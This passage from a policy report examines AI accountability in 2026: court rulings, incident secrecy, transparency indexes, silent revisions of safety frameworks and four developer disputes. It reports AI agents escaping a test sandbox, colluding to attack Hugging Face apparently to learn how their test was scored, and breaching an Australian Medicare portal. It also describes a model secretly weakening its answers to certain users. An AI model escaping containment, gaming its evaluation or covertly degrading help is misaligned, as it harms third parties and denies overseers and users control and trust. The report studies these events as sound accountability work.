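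Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

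The two decisions concern different designations, so one does not automatically cancel the other. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic, because any developer that updates its own models can influence them. This makes it hard for outsiders to predict which company the government might designate next.

Anthropic could bring these cases because the designations harmed it directly and it could pay for lawyers. Citizens who fear surveillance have a much harder time suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights workers could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Secrecy had kept them from learning whether they were being monitored. Members of the public therefore depended on Anthropic to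 raise their concerns about surveillance, but the company was free to settle or to argue only about its own rights.

Even so, litigation made the government defend its judgment in a court that could overrule it. A court might never have reviewed an informal decision to stop buying from Anthropic.

### Reasons for secrecy

Security is the strongest reason for keeping some information from the public. An incident report may describe a flaw that criminals could exploit, and a published test may help a developer train a model to pass it. But many of these risks lessen over time. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the US testing centre had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Once the vulnerabilities were fixed, officials had much less reason to keep them secret.

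Another reason for secrecy is candour. The UK and US testers depend on developers who can stop cooperating, and a company that expects bad publicity may define an incident narrowly enough to avoid reporting it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's website, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents. Such leniency might produce more reports, but if the reports are also secret, the public doesn't learn what happened and the companies face fewer consequences.

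The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker where the law already requires developers to report and penalises them if they don't, as California's does. Developers there still have some discretion, because they are usually the first to decide whether an event meets the definition of a reportable one.

Trade secrets deserve some protection too, since a competitor could copy a training method. But they are not a reason to keep the public from learning that a model got into a hospital's network, or when. The Knight Institute essay describes how the technology industry has still used trade secrecy to resist disclosure quite broadly.

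Secrecy mainly harms people who suspect that an office has failed, because they cannot tell whether it investigated and found nothing wrong or never investigated. Secrecy also weakens a main argument for SB 53, which Ziosi describes as a way to produce evidence for better policies later. Legislators can use confidential evidence, but independent researchers cannot check the conclusions they draw from it. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after their models break out of a test.

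California's aggregate report is a compromise between full publication and none. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) takes a similar approach, using tests of more than 30 models to describe how abilities and safeguards were changing. Such reports can show that a type of incident is becoming more common, but they don't identify a particular decision that someone could challenge.

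Aviation has made anonymous reports more useful. NASA collects reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mistakes, removes identifying details, and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations. This works partly because there are so many pilots. There are only a few large frontier developers, so an account of an incident detailed enough to be useful could identify the company even without its name.

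US road safety officials have gone further with driverless cars. Since 2021 they have required companies to report certain crashes, and they publish the data under each company's name. A company can ask them to withhold details it considers confidential business information. An AI office could similarly publish the developer's name, the date and the type of incident, and hold back technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw. It could also publish when it closed each case and what it decided. The hospitals would then know whether anyone had examined Northlake's model and, if nobody had, they could ask a legislator to find out why.

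## Measurements of what developers publish

The public cannot read most of what regulators receive, so outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose or are obliged to publish. Researchers measure these disclosures by scoring companies against checklists and comparing old and new versions of their documents. A company can do well on such measures without publishing anything a challenger could act on.

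### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities first published in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The category includes frontier models and many smaller ones. The researchers score each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide them into three groups:

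- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of people who produce data.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model and its release, including its abilities, its risks and the security of its weights.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports incidents.

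Each indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers.

For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote reports addressing every indicator. The researchers used public documents to write reports on six other companies, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

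Companies can dispute their scores before publication. Each received a draft and had a week for a first response, and many then exchanged emails or met with the researchers. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. The process catches mistakes and brings out new information, but companies also benefit from putting effort into their replies.

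### Three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 index but asked companies to submit reports. In these reports, companies disclosed information for the first time on an average of nearly 17 indicators each. Much of the rise in scores in 2024 therefore came from asking companies directly.

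In 2025 the companies' scores fell into three clusters. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) were far ahead. Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) were in the middle, and Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14) came last. The top three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Members of the public have the same reason to want information but much less bargaining power.

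Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. It had published a technical report on Llama 2, including the kinds of behaviour it restricted, but it published no such report on Llama 4. Mistral's score fell further, from 55 to 18, and OpenAI's fell from 49 to 35.

Companies disclosed the least about the make-up of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for their models' impact. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little about training data, and competition gives them a reason to hide how much computing power they use. But IBM earned every upstream point, so these pressures do not make disclosure impossible.

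The indicators on risk matter most to someone challenging a safety decision. Seven of the 13 companies published thresholds for unacceptable risk. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and four published their own risk tests when they released the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat those tests.

### Why the average fell

The index's average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had changed both the companies and the indicators. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points, so about two-thirds of the fall comes from the change in companies. Five companies left the index, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

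The remaining 5 or 6 points reflect both changes in what companies disclosed and changes to the indicators. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, derived 36 from old ones, and wrote 55 new ones. Several of the derived indicators are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's abilities in general terms, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

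Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so they may have lost points for information that the researchers could not find.

Some of the decline was real, as several important companies became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, while large gains by IBM and Writer kept the average from falling further. The 17-point fall nevertheless exaggerates the change at a typical company.

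A different set of questions can produce very different scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation in the EU's AI Act. The average was 64%. Two of Meta's older Llama 3.2 models scored 74%, more than twice Meta's score for Llama 4 in the index. The two scores cover different models and different questions, so neither is a general measure of how open Meta is.

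The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later. Its researchers scored models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 before California's SB 53 took effect and before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models, so their scores cannot show whether either law has helped. Wan and colleagues expect the training-data summaries the EU requires to raise future scores.

### A point that does not help the tenant

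All 13 companies earned the point for having a public change log. Consider the tenant whose chatbot helped with letters to landlords all spring and refused every one in autumn. The company's log might have three entries:

- 2 June: new model available to business customers
- 14 August: lower prices
- 9 September: general improvements to quality and safety.

This public change log would not help the tenant much. The September update may have caused the refusals, or the company may have changed a filter or the chatbot's hidden instructions, neither of which the log covers. The tenant still wouldn't know which rule changed or whether the company meant to block letters to landlords. A more useful entry would record that the chatbot had stopped helping with certain legal complaints, with the date and the reason.

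Real logs have similar gaps. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that let customers connect their own software to the companies' models. Eight kept a public log or release notes, but at most four described changes in how an existing model behaved, and only two flagged changes that mattered for safety. Over 19 months, DeepSeek repeatedly replaced the model it offered under the name "deepseek-chat". It recorded these changes in its release notes, but a customer who relied on the name alone could have missed them.

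A developer that lacks a figure can also earn the index's point for it by saying so and naming the supplier or customer that has it. This is fair to developers and tells outsiders where to ask next, but it makes high scores harder to interpret. Writer earned every point for usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Writer and IBM had both explained that they lacked important information from the businesses using their models.

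The 2025 edition also replaced the indicators on whether a company justified its decisions when it enforced its usage rules and whether users could appeal. The new indicators cover how often the company enforces its rules and how those rules vary between regions, so a company that stopped hearing appeals would probably keep the same score.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Because California can fine large developers for breaking their safety frameworks, a challenger needs to know when a framework changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks to measure how much readers can learn from the developers' own accounts of their revisions. In some cases, a developer had replaced the text without giving it a new version number.

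Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, from seven developers, in four steps:

1. List each commitment in the older version, from what the developer "must" do to what it "may" do.
2. Find the matching commitment in the newer version, and note any new ones.
3. Decide whether each change is material. A material change alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who is involved, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what consequence follows.
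4. Read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, and decide whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework concerns AI that greatly speeds up research and development. The older version compared progress with the rate in 2020–2024 and gave a doubling of that rate as an example. The newer version refers only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but an outsider would now find it harder to show that a model had crossed this one.

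Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account from the developer. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. The eight accounted revisions contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment or type of commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
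| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were silent, combines the last two rows. This seems a little harsh, because a changelog that points to the right part of a document helps a careful reader. The 30% figure is closer to what most people would call an unannounced change, and it is still high for documents that officials can enforce.

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a clause that left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in that version's changelog. If Northlake dropped its promise of outside testing in the same way, the hospitals might cite a sentence that no longer applied.

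Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the stricter standard, 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially. That share falls to just under half if the 173 entirely new commitments are included, so the study does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

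Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and decided the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. This is a weakness, especially since Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. But the share coded as unannounced was similar, at 52% and 55% for the two models and 58% for Zhu. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the finding that many changes go unannounced does not depend on small differences between coders.

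A reader with both versions of a document can find silent changes by comparing them line by line, and Anthropic has made this easier for five of its revisions by publishing a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of these and found that the marked copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries missed two. Anthropic did not publish a marked copy for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers cannot check that document's changelog against the old texts.

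By the stricter standard, the share of changes that were silent rose from 60% in the three revisions before California's law took effect to 67% in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are still too few to tell whether the law has made changes easier to follow. The law requires developers to justify material changes but not to list each one, and a general justification can easily leave out individual promises.

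### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, datasets and small applications, mostly from people and organisations that are not frontier developers. Each can have a description page called a card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4 million cards, as well as discussion threads and notes on file changes, for references to the EU's AI Act. The cards dated from September 2026, shortly after the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

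Two people classified the matches by hand and discarded many false ones, often because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language. Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act.

Of these, 1,128 contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some owners said that their model or dataset complied with the Act, and others told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. The statements focused on who was responsible and seldom explained what anyone had done to comply. A photographer cannot use a claim that a model complies with copyright rules to find out whether it was trained on their pictures.

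Most of the other cards offered material for learning about the Act or tools for checking compliance. In nine, the owner claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One owner relied on a computing threshold that appears only in the European Commission's non-binding guidance.

People can question a model's owner in Hugging Face's discussion threads, but few have used them to raise the Act. Of the 41 threads that mentioned it, 15 alleged a violation. One user started ten of these. Other people reported that user for spam in three of the ten, and owners hid two. Most of the other five concerned licences and copyright.

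Mojica-Hanke and colleagues caution that whether an owner mentions the Act does not establish whether they complied with it. An owner can publish everything the law requires without naming it. The search also covered only English text on public pages. Another study they cite checked 11,682 popular dataset cards for the information itself and found that only 3.5% described where the data came from. That figure better indicates what a challenger could use, but it does not show whether the descriptions are accurate.

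### From published to usable information

Counting documents can show that a company has made a statement, and repeating the count can show that the statement has changed, but checking whether it is true requires other evidence. IBM earned a point in the index for publishing a figure for the cost of one of its models, about $10 million, but a reader would need IBM's accounts to check it.

Safety claims are even harder to check, because an outsider first has to find the model that the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies. Seven published numerical safety results, but none of the seven gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model the company had tested. In its system card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can choose dated versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI does not say in the card which of them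 produced the results. If a researcher repeats a test and gets a worse score, OpenAI could reply that the researcher used a different version.

Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by naming a fixed version of the model it tested, but some of its results on dangerous abilities were the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check whether the version has changed. This suggests the obstacle is not mainly technical, although developers of closed models would still have to decide how much to reveal about their filters and hidden instructions.

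Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Six of the nine companies had terms that forbade, or could be read as forbidding, comparative tests by outsiders. Cohere scored higher than almost all the others on Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scorecard, yet its terms expressly ban using its service for benchmarking. One author did all the scoring, though the other checked the evidence. A company whose terms might cover independent tests would not necessarily enforce them against a researcher, but the terms could still discourage a small organisation that cannot afford a lawyer.

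Counts cannot show whether a document is complete either. A checklist can show that a company left out a listed item, but not that its system card describes nine tests and omits a tenth that went badly. An employee or an auditor with access to the company's records might notice the omission, but a reader of the card has no reason to suspect it.

These studies also did not cover how journalists, unions or patients' groups use what companies publish. There is some evidence that watchdogs use it. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework in February 2026, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It based its accusation on what OpenAI had published. That material was enough to make OpenAI respond publicly, but not to settle who was right.

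## Four disputes of 2026 between developers and outsiders

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February, it could quote from documents the company had published. In four later disputes, outsiders had less information. They learned of one problem from a single paragraph in a long system card, another from a notice that came months late, a third from something missing in three system cards, and the fourth from the victim of an attack.

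### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. One paragraph described a restriction on requests for help with developing frontier models, such as building the computer systems that train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for the restriction: such help might speed up other developers with weaker safeguards, and using Claude to build competing models already broke the company's terms of service.

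Fable 5 also had restrictions on hacking and biology. When a request triggered one, the user saw a notice and a less powerful model answered. Under the restriction on AI development, Fable 5 would instead still answer, but less helpfully than it could have. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original card's statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

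Anthropic disclosed the policy in the card, though headlines calling the limits covert and critics calling them secret sabotage can give the impression that it did not. The revised card's changelog confirms the disclosure in an 11 June entry, which says that a previous version had "described the initial version" of the safeguards. Anthropic did hide each use of the policy, so a user who asked for help with a training program and got poor advice could not tell whether the limits had weakened the answer or the model was bad at the task.

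*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. It came from open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it. They mostly appealed to the basic expectation that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, also objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

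By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though no court or regulator had taken part. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see whenever this happened. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would get a reason for each refusal.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, also quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to develop because they must withstand people probing them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can target requests more narrowly. By its account, hiding the limits therefore allowed it to release the model sooner and catch fewer legitimate requests.

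Anthropic warned that users might see more mistaken refusals after the change. But users can complain about a mistaken refusal or try another company's model, whereas they may spend weeks building on a weakened answer without knowing it was weakened.

Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, but Anthropic kept it and made it visible. That change did not address Howard's objection about unequal access.

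Several things may explain why Anthropic gave way so fast. Many of the critics used its models for their work. The fix was fairly easy, because the company already had a visible version for hacking and biology. Goldman also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, and that it had faced complaints earlier in the year about unannounced changes to its coding tool. The company's apology doesn't show which of these mattered.

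The dispute is good evidence that disclosure can help outsiders, since they needed only one paragraph to get a change within two days. But companies may also draw the wrong lesson from it, because there would probably have been no outcry if Anthropic had left the paragraph out. Users had little chance of discovering the limits for themselves.

Anthropic announced this revision more clearly than many that Zhu studied, but the section on new safeguards now describes only the visible version. Readers can find the old wording because others copied it, including Willison and Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

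### The Medicare portal

Also in June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The government therefore learned of the breach at least two months after it happened. Until then, officials could not ask OpenAI what the agent had opened or decide whether to warn anyone. The public was in an even weaker position, because people would normally hear about such a breach from the government.

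It matters when OpenAI found out. If its staff knew in June, they kept quiet for months about a break-in at a public health service. If they found the breach much later, they had failed to notice what their own agent was doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, gives some support to the second explanation. It lists attacks that OpenAI and others had identified since the one on Hugging Face in July, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. This apparently refers to Medicare, although the state names no country.

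The prime minister judged the conduct separately from the damage. Someone who breaks into a clinic and takes nothing has still broken in. California's SB 53 focuses mainly on the damage. If the same agent had broken into a Californian health portal and done as little damage, OpenAI might not have had to tell the state, let alone the portal's operators.

Data breach laws may not fill this gap. California, for example, requires hacked companies to disclose breaches, but a company can't disclose a breach it hasn't noticed. When an AI agent does the hacking, the agent's developer may be the only one with a record of it.

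Once the Australian government knew, it was a much stronger forum than the researchers who objected to Fable 5's limits. It could question OpenAI publicly and propose new laws, and Information Age ran a headline in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. The prime minister's condemnation was also a consequence in Bovens's sense, though a mild one. But Australians could not start any of this, because they did not know there was anything to complain about.

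### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a new claim about OpenAI. It was easier to check than the group's first because it concerned an omission rather than the meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that it commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk:

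- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control.

For each of four kinds of risk, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own precautions. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

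The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following the framework. The group did not claim that the framework was too weak.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

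This reply is stronger for some risks than for others. The public had an assessment of Astra's hacking abilities, because OpenAI had rated them "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. In September, outsiders had more reason to ask about this risk than any other, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test.

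Each tier determines which precautions OpenAI has promised, so a reader who doesn't know a model's tier cannot tell which promises apply to it. Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, promised outside testing only for models in its top tier. The hospitals could not accuse it of breaking that promise without knowing the model's tier.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, and the statements that Forlini quotes do not address this. If it did, the dispute would depend on whether the framework promised publication or only assessment. SB 53 separately requires summaries, but these might not have to include the tiers.

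It is also unclear how far the newer document binds the company. OpenAI's reply suggests that it only explains how existing practices comply with the law, in which case outsiders can hardly hold the company to it. The Midas Project reads it as a set of promises that SB 53 makes binding, and this reading fits the law better. If a developer could satisfy the law with one document and test its models under another, readers would be unsure which promises count.

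The accusation appeared in Fortune, as in February. Fortune asked the company about it and got a general answer. The Midas Project still could not seek a fine itself. Two months later the Attorney General sued OpenAI, but mainly over a different matter.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face discovered an intrusion into its systems in July. It stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At that point the public knew only that the attacker seemed to be an automated AI agent.

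On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. They had been taking a test of hacking skills in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. The California Attorney General's complaint cites OpenAI's account that the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

SB 53 did not require either company to publish this, according to KQED, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still thinks it is strong but does not consider the work finished.

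Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with the skill to detect the agents and a public platform from which to describe them, whereas a small hospital might have noticed only that its computers were slow.

In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI also said that the incident had not affected customer data. It presumably meant its own customers' data, since Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

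METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack from outside both companies. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

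The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to get. If they were only trying to get the answers, OpenAI could reduce the risk by guarding the answers better. If they were trying to find out how the company scored their work, similar behaviour could appear in almost any test with a score, including tests that have no answers to steal. METR gave officials and the public a way to check what OpenAI and Hugging Face had told them, though it could not punish anyone.

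### California's lawsuit

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

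No court has yet ruled on whether the state's allegations are true. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The state also says the company made misleading public assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant monitoring, and it blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

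Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of them.

The number doesn't show how serious the other incidents were. A loss of control might be an agent briefly opening a web page it should not have, or an agent breaking into a hospital. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI published the worst cases and left out trivial ones. The state says it can't tell either, because OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of.

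Bonta alleges that this was part of wider resistance to the investigation. The state says its subpoenas produced only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also describes the suit as accusing the company of repeatedly obstructing the inquiry. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the September subpoena, so OpenAI might argue that it was still gathering documents, but that would not explain an outright refusal, if the state can prove one.

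OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, rejected that account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

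The last point has some merit. Johnson reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a shared problem is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not list SB 53, but the state could still use an SB 53 violation to support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much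 like a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

The older laws apply whether or not the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical incident. They also let the state seek more than a fine. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from those practices.

The fines look small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

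Public nuisance law may also let the state act before anyone is hurt. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks. Unlike the hospitals worried about Northlake, a state suing on behalf of the public can argue that the risk itself must stop, but it still has to persuade the court that untested or poorly monitored AI agents legally count as a nuisance.

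Bonta compared AI with cars and toys, which companies cannot build or test without proper safeguards if the products might hurt people. This standard, which OpenAI did not write and cannot revise, is much more demanding than the one the Midas Project invoked. It is also vaguer, so the two sides will probably spend much of the case arguing about which safeguards would have been proper in July 2026.

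So far the suit has not visibly changed how OpenAI tests its models. The company announced its new safeguards in August, before the state's investigation became public, so the attack and the publicity around it are more likely to have prompted them.

### The four cases on Bovens's conditions

Bovens's conditions for accountability are information, debate and judgment. The disputes met them to very different degrees.

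| Dispute | Information | Debate | Judgment and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic disclosed the policy in its system card | Researchers and journalists could ask questions but not compel answers | Bad publicity; Anthropic made the limits visible |
| Medicare | The government heard at least two months later | The government could question OpenAI once it knew | The prime minister condemned the incident; a crackdown was planned |
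| Risk tiers | The framework and system cards were public, but contained no tiers for the new models | Fortune got a general reply | Bad publicity; a fine only if the Attorney General sues |
| Hugging Face | The victim, OpenAI, METR and the state each supplied part of the account | The state can issue subpoenas, and a court can hear both sides | Possible fines and court orders, still undecided |

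Publicity was the weakest forum but got the fastest result. Nobody could have ordered Anthropic to change Fable 5, but it did so within two days, while California had no judgment against OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. These cases don't show that publicity works better than courts, because Anthropic had little to lose by changing one feature for people who could take their business elsewhere. A patient whose records are in a government database is not OpenAI's customer, so they have no business to withdraw. Publicity also left the more important part of Anthropic's policy in place.

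The risk-tier dispute shows how much the second condition matters. Knowing whether OpenAI's staff had assigned tiers to the three models would have narrowed the argument considerably. The Midas Project could ask in public but had no power to make the company answer, and it can only respond to a refusal by publishing another accusation. Bonta does have that power, because he can ask a judge to deal with a refusal, but even he says that the company gave his office very little.

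Outsiders can also sue without waiting for an official. Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). These groups chose their own timing and demands, which the Midas Project could not do under SB 53. They may still face the obstacles to suing that Cohen and Suzor describe.

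SB 53 played a limited part in these disputes. It gave the Midas Project a published framework and legal grounds to complain when OpenAI seemed not to follow it. But it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the caption of the state's complaint lists two other laws. In the other disputes, outsiders relied on older, more general standards: a developer should tell people when it refuses them, tell a victim what it has done, and not endanger or mislead the public.

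### Disputes that never became public

These four cases cannot show how often challenges to developers fail, since each is known because somebody discovered the problem and published it. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting undiscovered problems, complaints that companies ignored, and investigations that officials closed without an announcement. No one outside the companies and public bodies has a list of these.

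A count of incidents made in July would have left out the Medicare breach, although it had already happened. A count based on OpenAI's public disclosures would have left out more than 50 of the incidents that the company allegedly admitted to the state. Those came to light only because a state official opened an investigation in response to an attack on a company that was able to detect it.

A company's silence is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had similar escapes without disclosing them. Within two months, both Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another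 company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026).

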